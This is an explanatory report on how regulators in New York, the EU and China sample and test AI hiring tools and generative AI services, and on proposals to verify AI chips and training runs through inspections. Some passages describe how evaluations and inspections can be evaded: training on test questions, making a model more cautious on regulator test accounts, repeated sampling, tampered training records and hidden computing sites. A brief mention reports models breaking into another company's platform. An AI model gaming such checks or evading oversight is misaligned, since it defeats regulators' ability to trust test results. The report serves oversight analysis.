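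Some of the weakness should be easy to fix. DLA Piper reports that the department had a formal workbook for these reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but used neither. But even a careful reviewer can't tell from a posted summary whether the auditor's figures are true, or whether the tool has changed since the audit. Checking either requires access to the data or the software.

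### Why a missing audit proves nothing

The 32 companies had all published an audit, so they were probably more compliant than most. *Null Compliance* (2024) covered a broader group of 391 employers, drawn at random from a list made up mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the employers' websites as a determined job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

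The researchers could not tell how many of the other 95% were breaking the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, or might use one in a way the law doesn't cover. It might have sent notices by email, or put the audit where the students couldn't find it. It might also have ignored the law, or paid for an audit and hidden a bad result. The researchers use the term *null compliance* for this situation, where nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and another said it used these tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City.

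A larger sample would not solve this problem, because the visible evidence can be the same whether compliance is high or low. If 20 out of 400 employers have posted audits and only those 20 use a covered tool, compliance is perfect. If 200 use one, 90% of those employers are in violation.

The audits that employers do post may also be unrepresentative. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the study were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

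Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad result, because publishing it could help someone sue them for discrimination. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for a year of violations at $547,500. If an employer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being caught, the expected fine is about $550, which is probably less than the cost of an audit.

A register would remove much of this uncertainty. For example, the city could require every employer above a certain size to file a yearly statement that names its hiring tools or says it uses none. Failing to file would be a violation that anyone could see, and the department could check a random sample of the employers that claimed to have no covered tool. A separate law already sets a similar requirement for city agencies, which must report their algorithmic tools each year. According to City & State (2026), the latest report listed a record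 number of tools, though the city still relies on agencies to report their own.

Software vendors know who their customers are, so their reports could provide an independent check on employers' statements, much as banks' reports of interest do for the IRS. But Local Law 144 puts duties only on employers and employment agencies, and *Null Compliance* points out that the city has no regulatory power over developers based elsewhere.

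### What the city has changed

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and staff training. It also said it would consult the technology office, monitor whether employers' audits are up to date, and sometimes ask for interviews or demonstrations of a tool. These changes should make its reviews more likely to detect violations.

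They will do less to increase the number of employers the department reviews. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department cited limited resources and declined to create a process for finding violations by means other than complaints. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations that the comptroller's staff had identified.

The department has since gained resources and a more aggressive leader. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased its budget and staff, and that it now has a research and analytics division. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In a speech in autumn 2026, he emphasised enforcing existing laws against technology companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. It is unclear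 how much of the added budget and staff is used to oversee hiring tools, since the department is also pursuing hidden fees, personalised pricing and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

### Product checks under the EU's AI Act

The EU regulates AI systems as products. Companies must make sure a system meets the rules before they sell it, and national *market surveillance authorities* carry out checks afterwards. These authorities work under Regulation 2019/1020, which also covers goods such as toys and machinery. They must check products "on an adequate scale" by reviewing documents and, where appropriate, testing samples. They must also prioritise checks by risk, considering the possible hazard, the company's record and consumer complaints.

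The regulation doesn't specify how many checks are adequate, so an AI authority in the EU could check very few systems without clearly breaking the rule. By contrast, the EU sets percentages for checks on certain food imports, and China's standard for generative AI services gives sample sizes.

Its powers are much stronger than those of the students in New York. Under the general regulation, an authority can open an investigation without a complaint, inspect a company's premises unannounced and buy samples under a false identity. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* adds that authorities can monitor AI systems remotely and obtain documentation, data sets and source code. The Act allows access to source code only on a reasoned request, and only when other ways of checking the system have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

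An authority could use these powers to test a hiring tool much as it would test a toy. It could buy access under another name and submit realistic CVs from two groups of equally qualified applicants. If the tool selects 50% of one group and 40% of the other (an impact ratio of 0.8), about 390 CVs from each group would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. This would be far cheaper than inspecting a factory. But the result would apply only to the version and settings tested, because each customer may set up the tool differently and the vendor can update it overnight.

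### Which duties apply and which are postponed

Many of the duties that authorities will enforce don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, it postponed the main high-risk duties by 16 months for uses listed in the Act and by 12 months for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The dates below also draw on the European Commission's *AI Act* and on 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

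| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Eight bans, including one on emotion recognition at work | February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot, and labelling deepfakes | August 2, 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks in AI-generated content | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on sale |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent | December 2, 2026 |
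| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs or scoring exams | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for AI safety components in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

A CV-sorting tool that New York employers have had to audit since 2023 will therefore face no high-risk duties in the EU for another year. Until then, authorities can intervene if a tool does something the AI Act bans, such as reading employees' emotions.

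The Act also requires providers to register most high-risk systems for listed uses in an EU database before selling them. As adopted in 2024, it also requires them to register any system in the listed fields that they decide is exempt because it poses no significant risk. An authority could then sample the exemptions and check whether they are justified, which is impossible in New York. But authorities can't rely on the database as a full register until the high-risk rules apply.

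Even then, the database will mostly list products rather than the organisations that use them. Public bodies must register their use of a high-risk system, but private employers generally do not have to, so one entry for a CV-sorting tool could cover thousands of employers that use different settings. Some deployers, mainly public services, banks and insurers, will also have to send the authorities an assessment of how their system affects fundamental rights. That duty starts in December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

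### Authorities that are not ready

Every EU country had to name its authorities for the AI Act by August 2, 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, found that the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries in March 2026. The list marked the national decision as still pending for three of those eight, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain.

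The list is an imperfect measure of readiness, because a country may have an authority that the Commission hasn't listed, and a listed authority may have nobody available to test AI systems. But the delays have practical effects. When the transparency rules took effect in August 2026, Denmark had not named a national supervisor, so people there had no national route for complaints, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

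There seems to be no public EU-wide count of staff at the national authorities. The best-known staffing figure is for the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the office gained its main enforcement powers. A unit of that size can't also check hiring tools in 27 countries.

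National authorities don't appear to have published any results from checks or coordinated sweeps of AI systems under the Act. Uuk reports that governments shared their experience of market surveillance at a meeting in Brussels on November 18, 2026, so some work is under way. Marcelin notes that researchers worry that leaving so much to national authorities could make enforcement uneven. If enforcement is uneven, a company with a questionable product may prefer to sell it where checks are rare.

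### Complaints, documents and sampling as sources of cases

The Commission calls complaints an essential contribution to enforcing the Act. Receiving them takes few of an authority's resources, and they can reveal harms that don't appear in any document, especially when they come from a company's own staff. In August 2026 the AI Office opened separate channels for whistleblowers, for the public and for companies that build on general-purpose models. But New York's record shows that an authority can infer little from a lack of complaints, and complaints will be rare wherever people don't know that a system has made a decision about them.

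Authorities can also find cases in the documents that companies must produce. One official can read many audit summaries in a week, and some errors, such as an out-of-date audit, are obvious. In New York, however, this method reaches only employers that publish something. If an employer that posts a flawed audit is more likely to face questions than one that posts nothing, the reviews give employers a reason to post nothing. Company documents can also come late. Yicai's report quotes a leading member of the European Parliament who complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into another AI company's platform.

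Proactive sampling can reach companies that have attracted no complaints and published nothing. In New York, the department could start without a register of hiring tools. It could draw 300 employers at random from current job advertisements and require each to say which hiring software it uses and how much weight it gives the output. Suppose 40% use a covered tool and half of those have no valid audit. If the answers are accurate, the department would find about 60 violators and could estimate that 41% to 59% of employers with a covered tool are in violation.

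The department may face a legal challenge if it tries this. *Null Compliance* says that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the comptroller's staff concluded that proactive enforcement is allowed. The law doesn't make penalties depend on a complaint, and WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. A court might still have to decide whether the department can demand records from an employer that nobody has accused. Some employers would also give false answers, so the department would need to check a random part of the sample against software demonstrations or purchase records.

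EU authorities have clearer powers, and they could begin with the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot. An official can check this in minutes by opening a company's website, without warning the company or asking for its help. Officials could draw the sample from a list of large online shops, for example, so they would not need a register of chatbots. If they checked 300 random shops with chatbots and found no failures, the rule of three would put the share that break the rule below about 1%, with 95% confidence. These checks would not show whether CV-sorting software complies with the law. For that, the authority would need test data and much more time for each system.

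## China's sampling standard for generative AI services

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, specifies how many items a company should test and how many may fail, which neither New York's law nor the EU's AI Act does. The standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has been in effect since November 1, 2025. It provides a sampling plan for the training data and answers of a single service, such as a chatbot or an image generator, but doesn't cover how authorities should choose which services to inspect.

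### Whom the standard covers

The standard mainly targets services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include most generative AI open to the public. It supports compulsory filing under the 2023 interim measures (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*) of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. They therefore don't cover a model that a laboratory uses only internally, however capable it is.

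The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which is not legally binding. But companies must complete a safety assessment and file before they launch a covered service, and the standard describes what a good assessment contains. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the 2024 draft written for the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise, suggests that the standard might therefore become binding in practice. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu were among the organisations that drafted it. They know what is technically feasible, but they also have an interest in tests they can pass.

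### The numbers in the plan

Appendix B of the standard gives these minimum samples and pass marks:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum random sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
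| Answers to test questions, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

An item is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight of these are breaches of "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the state, promotion of terrorism, and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and 12 are commercial violations or harm to other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical advice.

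The company draws the 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which it must update every month. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the others. The last row of the table covers questions that a cautious model might avoid, such as those about Chinese history, culture and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

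The standard also sets a limit for each source of training data, such as a website. The company must check a random sample before collecting anything, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. It must check again after collection. The standard sets no sample size for these checks, which makes the limit less strict than it looks. If a company examines 100 items, a source with 8% illegal or harmful content has about an 18% chance of passing. With 1,000 items, the chance is well under 0.1%.

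### What a sample of 4,000 can show

Under the 96% rule, a data set passes if reviewers find no more than 160 bad items among 4,000. The table shows how often data sets of different quality would pass if reviewers recognised every bad item.

| Share of the data set that is bad | Bad items expected in the sample | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 120 | Over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 140 | 96% |
| 4% | 160 | 52% |
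| 4.5% | 180 | 7% |
| 5% | 200 | 0.2% |

A data set that is 5% bad almost always fails the test and one that is 3% bad almost always passes, whether it contains a million items or a billion. A large data set can therefore pass with a lot of bad material in it, since 3% of a billion items is 30 million.

The precision also depends on how reliably reviewers spot bad items. If they miss a fifth of them, a data set that is 5% bad appears to be 4% bad, and its chance of passing rises from 0.2% to about half. The standard requires written procedures for recognising each risk in a model's answers, which should make marking more consistent, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how many bad items reviewers miss.

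The software check has almost no sampling error because the sample is so large (10% of a billion items is 100 million). Its result depends almost entirely on how well the software recognises bad content. Companies also use keywords and classification models (programs that sort content into categories) to filter the data before training. If a company checks its data with the same program that filtered it, the program will miss the same items again and the data will seem almost perfectly clean.

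### Why a pass rate misses rare, severe faults

A pass rate works well for faults that are common but do little harm each time. If a chatbot gives a stereotyped answer to 15% of questions about occupations, cutting the rate to 5% prevents most of the harm, and a sample of 1,000 is large enough to show the improvement.

Suppose instead that one training item in a million contains workable instructions for making a dangerous weapon. By the earlier detection formula, a sample of 4,000 has about a 0.4% chance of including one. Even if a reviewer found one, the data set would pass, because the limit allows 159 more bad items. In a data set of a billion items, the software check would probably draw about 100 such items, but they would hardly lower the pass rate, which has to reach 98%.

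The same applies to answers. A fault that appears in one answer in a million would occur about 100 times a day in a service that gives 100 million answers a day. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 3 million answers without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a fault is rarer than one in a million. People can't check that many by hand, and software could do it only if it reliably recognised the fault.

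With a single pass rate, a model can also pass despite failing completely on one subject. Suppose a model gives unacceptable answers to every question about terrorism but answers all others acceptably. If the question bank has the minimum 2,000 questions, with 50 on terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. The model will score about 97.5% and pass easily. It would usually pass the refusal test too, because that test allows 15 failures in 300 questions and only about 12 of the questions would be on terrorism.

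A separate pass mark for each risk would expose this model, but the scores for other risks would be imprecise because the samples are small. Even a perfect score on 25 questions is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 11% on similar questions. Each severe risk therefore needs many more questions, as well as testers who deliberately try to make the model fail. Bit Wise points out that the draft standard did not require this kind of adversarial testing, and the output test in the final version also relies on questions from the bank. The standard requires companies to check regularly for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), but sets no sample size or pass mark for these checks.

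The sampling plan is mainly a tool for controlling content, especially political content, and was probably never meant to address the most extreme dangers. In an earlier technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), TC260 told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons. The draft national standard dropped that passage, and the final version lists 31 risks, none of them specific to these dangers.

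### Companies test first, then the authorities

Companies may run the standard's tests themselves or hire an outside agency, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that essentially none had hired one. A company that tests itself writes the questions, draws the sample and marks the answers, so it has even more control over the result than the polluting factories in Gujarat had when they hired their own auditors.

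A company can improve its score in several ways without making its service safer. If 4.5% of its data set is bad, it has a 7% chance of passing on one sample, but about a 50% chance if it draws ten samples and reports the best. It could also train the model on the test questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it. If the company uses the same questions for both, a high score may show only that the model has learned those answers. Agencies have also begun coaching companies for the tests, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025), which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

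The authorities therefore run their own tests before launch. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau describes the procedure in its guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. The company submits its documents and test accounts to the provincial internet regulator, which reviews the documents and tests the model. If the service passes, the national regulator conducts a second review and technical evaluation. A company that fails changes its documents or its model and applies again.

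Some test accounts include the company's content filters and others do not, so officials can see whether the model itself gives acceptable answers or the filters are hiding bad ones. But the company knows which accounts the officials use, so it could make the model more cautious there, much as a factory can clean up before an announced visit. Officials could guard against this by repeating some questions from ordinary accounts.

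Little is publicly known about what officials ask. Euronews (2024) reported that their questions covered political topics and President Xi Jinping. Chinese lawyers interviewed in 2024 for Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* said testing could take several rounds. Some said the CAC had outsourced testing to other agencies, and accounts differed on whether provincial offices ran tests or just forwarded documents.

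Officials may also expect more than the standard requires. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of the required 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%. NetEase benefits if companies think the process is demanding, but its advice fits the lawyers' accounts of repeated testing.

The CAC publishes a list of the services that complete filing but not of the attempts that fail, so outsiders can't calculate how often official tests find a problem that the company's own assessment missed. That rate would be the best available measure of how far to trust the companies' assessments.

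### Services built on a filed model

By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps and functions had completed registration, a lighter process for products that directly use an already filed model. At the end of 2025 there were 748 filings and 435 registrations, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). In ten months, filings rose by two thirds and registrations more than doubled.

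Local offices register apps that use an already filed model, and the Guangzhou guide exempts these apps from submitting a safety assessment report. This saves the authorities from testing the same model hundreds of times. But an app's own instructions and documents can change how the model answers, so the filed model's test results don't fully apply to every app that uses it.

An app must display its model's name and either the model's filing number or the app's own registration number. Officials who find a fault in a filed model can use this information to trace the apps that depend on it. New York has no comparable way to trace which employers use a faulty hiring tool.

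The rules are less clear for modified models. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a company that sells services to foreign developers, fine-tuned models and models that a company runs independently require full filing. This would be sensible, since fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, but a commercial guide is weak evidence of how officials apply the rules. The 2024 technical document required any service built on another company's model to use a filed one, but the final standard does not.

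The number of filings already strained the CAC in 2024, when it had approved fewer than 200 models. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was considering thorough checks only for a smaller group of high-risk models. In September and October 2026 alone, 133 services completed filing and 224 products completed registration.

### Checks after launch and "double random" inspection

A test before launch covers only the version that officials saw. The standard requires a new assessment after an important update, but the company carries it out itself, and Bit Wise found little in the draft to explain which updates count as important. A company that changes its model every few weeks could treat each change as minor, even if the model ends up very different from the one that passed.

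Bit Wise reports that the CAC stays in contact with companies after their services launch, as it does with other online platforms. Woo (2025) reported in *China is worried AI threatens party rule* that during a three-month campaign officials removed 960,000 pieces of AI-generated content that they considered illegal or harmful. This figure doesn't show what share of services were breaking the rules. It is also unclear whether officials routinely re-test filed services.

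China has a general inspection method that could fill this gap, called "double random, one public" (双随机、一公开), which the central government began promoting in 2015. An agency chooses businesses to inspect at random, assigns inspectors at random and publishes the results. Random selection limits favouritism in the choice of businesses, and it is harder for a business to build a relationship with an inspector who is assigned at random. Neither the AI standard nor the CAC's latest filing announcement mentions the method, so it is unclear whether local offices use it for AI services.

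The CAC's list of filed services would make such a draw easy. If it selected 150 of the 1,245 services each year, each would have a 12% chance of a re-test, whatever its earlier results. If all 150 passed, the CAC could be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% of filed services would fail the same test. A separate draw from the registered apps would show whether the lighter process lets through more problems. Neither draw would cover services that had never filed, so the CAC would still need to look for those through app stores, complaints and its own searches.

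## Proposals to inspect AI chips, training runs and hidden computing sites

Some researchers propose inspecting the chips and computation that produce an AI model instead of the model itself. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and chips are easier to count than copies of software. An authority could therefore register the chips and inspect a sample of them, much as the IRS audits a sample of tax returns. No law or treaty in force requires this. So far there are detailed calculations, a few small pilots and a US bill on tracking exported chips.

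### Snapshots from a random sample of chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme to enforce limits on very large training runs. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Software built into the chip would save a copy of those weights at random times, about once every ten days. It would also record a hash, a short fingerprint that matches only that copy. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.

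An inspector would later pick chips at random from the register, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to provide the record of the training run that produced those weights, and the inspector would check whether that run broke the rules.

All the chips in a training run work on the same project, so inspecting one of them can expose the whole run. Unlike in most inspection regimes, the violator's chance of being caught is therefore the same as the chance that inspectors find at least one violation.

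Shavit's sampling relation is a version of the earlier detection formula. Let *H* be the number of operations in a run that the inspector wants to catch, *a* the number that one chip can perform in a day, *T* the length of the run in days and *N* the number of chips the owner has. The run needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips, so the share of chips involved is *p* = *H*/(*aTN*). A chip that took part provides evidence only if it saved a snapshot. If chips save *f* snapshots a day on average and the inspector draws a new sample every *m* days, the chance of this is *s* = 1 − e^(−*fm*), or 95% with *f* = 0.1 and *m* = 30. For confidence *C*, the number of chips to inspect in each period is

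*n* = [ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *ps*)] × *m*/*T*.

The last factor accounts for the several rounds of inspection that a long run goes through. A snapshot is incriminating only if the chip saved it after the run passed the legal limit, so Shavit's guarantee covers runs that reach at least twice the limit.

At 90% confidence, the number of inspections a year is about 2.4 times the number of such runs the owner's chips could complete in a year. The table gives Shavit's figures for owners of Nvidia H100 chips. A dash means the owner has too few chips to finish the run in a year.

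| Size of run, in operations | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ (PaLM) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ | – | – | 58 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they occupy more of the chips. Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. At 1,000 chips per inspector a year, that would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 in 2021. But the workload grows in proportion to the world's computing capacity, so ten times as many chips would take about 2,300 inspectors unless governments also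 raised the limit on run size.

### What researchers have built and disputed since

Shavit did not work out how to tell whether a developer's record of a training run is genuine, which is an essential part of the proposal. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so an inspector would repeat only a few segments and compare the results. In 2023 the available methods for doing this were unreliable. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a faster way to fingerprint each step of training. The method can also prove that a developer did not use particular data.

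Researchers also disagree about how much to rely on the chips themselves. *If you can't trust then verify* argues that rival states are unlikely to trust the same chip design but can agree to physical inspection. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) therefore proposes adding monitoring equipment to existing data centres. The equipment could use off-the-shelf parts, but inspectors would have to check that it was wired and installed correctly.

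Pilots are at an early stage. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned test on two servers with eight H100s each. An independent team will try to defeat the verification system, and the organisers have promised to publish the results either way. Amodo is building a pilot system that repeats computations to check them, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. A test on 16 chips can reveal technical weaknesses, but not whether inspectors could inspect a data centre with 100,000.

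Physical inspection needs less new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as usable now, though labour-intensive. The paper rates the strictest form of audit, which adds continuous monitoring and destructive testing of hardware samples, as not yet feasible.

### How nuclear inspectors use random selection

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and the IAEA checks their declarations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the IAEA combines scheduled and random inspections. Inspectors typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a country could turn the material into a weapon. They also visit at random times, with at least 24 hours' notice under the standard agreements and as little as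 two hours under newer ones.

Inside a facility, inspectors make quick, rough measurements of many containers to detect a large amount missing from a few. They then measure a random sample more precisely to detect small amounts missing from many. For the most sensitive material, they make the sample large enough for a 90% to 95% chance of detection.

The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. It oversees about 700 facilities, so each received about four visits a year on average, whereas the FDA visits most drug plants less than once a year. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022.

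Baker found no case of a country diverting a significant quantity of material from a declared facility under these safeguards. Countries that broke the rules used secret facilities instead, as Iraq did when it came close to building a nuclear weapon. The IAEA has investigated undeclared facilities in four countries, and in three of them it learned of the sites mainly from intelligence agencies. Its inspections therefore seem to deter violations at declared sites, but they may also push violators towards undeclared ones.

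For AI, Baker suggests short-notice inspections at random times, with inspectors choosing chips at random from the list for that site. If a violation used 100,000 chips for a year, out of 2.5 billion worldwide, inspectors would need to examine about 58,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching it. If it used only 10,000 chips, they would need to examine 580,000 a year. Baker roughly estimates that the IAEA examines 140,000 items a year, so the workloads are broadly comparable.

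Baker concludes that the task would be manageable, but only after substantial preparation, including finding a way to inspect chips without exposing commercial or state secrets. The comparison is also limited because uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, which makes them much easier to track than chips.

### Checks on exported chips

US export controls are the closest existing equivalent to a chip inspection regime. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces them, already conducts on-site inspections. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips at each data centre they visit. It also suggests a new method, requiring buyers to send back randomly chosen chips at short notice.

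Inspectors would need to know which chips should be at each site, but BIS's records mostly show past shipments, not current stock. Avellar and Grunewald propose requiring more buyers to keep inventories. They also advise inspectors to check that equipment works and to verify the identities of the people who meet them, citing a 2026 indictment over an alleged attempt to deceive inspectors.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as only one of several options. That version doesn't require visits to be random or unannounced, so a smuggler might have time to prepare.

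According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but a congressman who supports the bill said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them. In November, Congress was considering adding the bill and two other chip-security bills to its annual defence bill. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported on December 4 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip-export bills, but Congress had not yet passed the package.

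Nvidia already has a tracking tool that covers about 100,000 chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The tool locates chips to within about 20 miles at best. That may be enough to show that a chip has left the country, but an inspector would still have to find the building.

### How many visits would find a hidden site

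Sampling from a register can't find chips that are missing from it. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated how inspectors could find unregistered computing sites in the United States. The smallest sites in the analysis have 16 H100 chips. A draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require registration of any group of chips with more computing power than that. With cooling, 16 H100s use about 26 kilowatts around the clock, roughly as much as 20 homes.

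Electricity records would expose most such sites that have their own meter. Records can't rule out a site that shares a meter with a large business, so inspectors would have to visit a random sample of those businesses. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 US sites use enough electricity to be candidates. The table shows how many visits a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a hidden network within two years, if the network's only limit is the speed of its chips.

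| Size of training run, in operations | 16 chips per site | 128 chips per site | 2,048 chips per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 24,112 visits (13 sites) | 8,239 (2 sites) | 329 (1 site) |
| 10²⁶ | 2,649 (131 sites) | 1,627 (18 sites) | 329 (1 site) |
| 10²⁷ | 267 (1,313 sites) | 181 (174 sites) | 77 (12 sites) |

A larger training run needs more sites, so a random visit is more likely to find one. Sites with more chips are also easier to find because fewer businesses use that much electricity, which leaves fewer places to check.

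OSHA, whose random inspections reduced workplace injuries in the trials described earlier, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Every figure in the table is lower than that, but the table assumes that inspectors always find the chips when they visit the right site. If they find them only half the time, the number of visits doubles, to about 48,000 in the hardest case. In a separate scenario less favourable to the inspector, Parshall estimates that the hardest case would take about 40,000 visits even if every visit is accurate. Searching a factory for one rack of computers could also take longer than a safety inspection.

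A 95% chance of detection may not deter everyone. In Parshall's version of Becker's test, a violator who is caught loses the gain (*g*) and incurs the penalty (*F*), so a violation is worthwhile only if the detection probability is below *g*/(*g* + *F*). At 95%, the gain would have to be more than 19 times the penalty. A group that expected enormous benefits from an advanced model might still take the risk. Raising the target to 99% takes about 1.4 times as many visits.

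The analysis leaves out sites that generate their own power off the grid. It also assumes that inspectors can trust the electricity data, which is more plausible for a government policing its own companies than for one checking a rival state.

### Re-running a sample of the computation

Finding a chip doesn't reveal whether it did the work its owner reported. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system built to check this for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model. These customers supply the data and settings but never see the model's weights.

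AFTUNE divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. The company sends the customer hashes of the numbers that enter and leave each block. After training, the customer picks blocks at random, and a secure part of the company's computer system reruns them and compares the results. The company must therefore commit to its records before it learns which blocks the customer will check. KPMG, by contrast, was able to revise its files after it learned which audits inspectors had selected.

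Suppose a training run has 1,000 blocks and the company has tampered with 100 of them. Re-running 10 random blocks gives about a 65% chance of catching the tampering (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and re-running 29 gives about 95%. But if the company tampered with only one block, re-running 10 would have a 1% chance of catching it.

Targeting can help when the customer knows where a problem would appear. Jin and colleagues calculated detection rates for a model with 8 billion parameters (weights). If a tenth of the training examples were corrupted, re-running a random 20% of all blocks would detect the problem 36% of the time. Re-running 10% of the blocks that take in the data would detect it 98% of the time. Changes to a small part of the model in a single step are much harder to find. If the company changed a tenth of the parameters, re-running half of all blocks would miss the change half the time.

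Keeping the necessary records slowed the training of a 14-billion-parameter model by 11% to 28%. A regulator could adapt the method to check a developer's own training runs, but it would need a reliable statement of the data and settings the developer was supposed to use. It would also have to trust the secure hardware that repeats the work.

### Correct training and harmful behaviour

A developer can use only the data and computing power it declared and still produce a model that helps someone make a weapon. Jin and colleagues distinguish their checks from tests of behaviour, which look for known faults but can't confirm that a company followed the agreed training procedure. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that even developers find many properties of their models hard to verify directly, which is one reason to monitor computing power instead, although computing power is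 only a rough guide to what a model can do.

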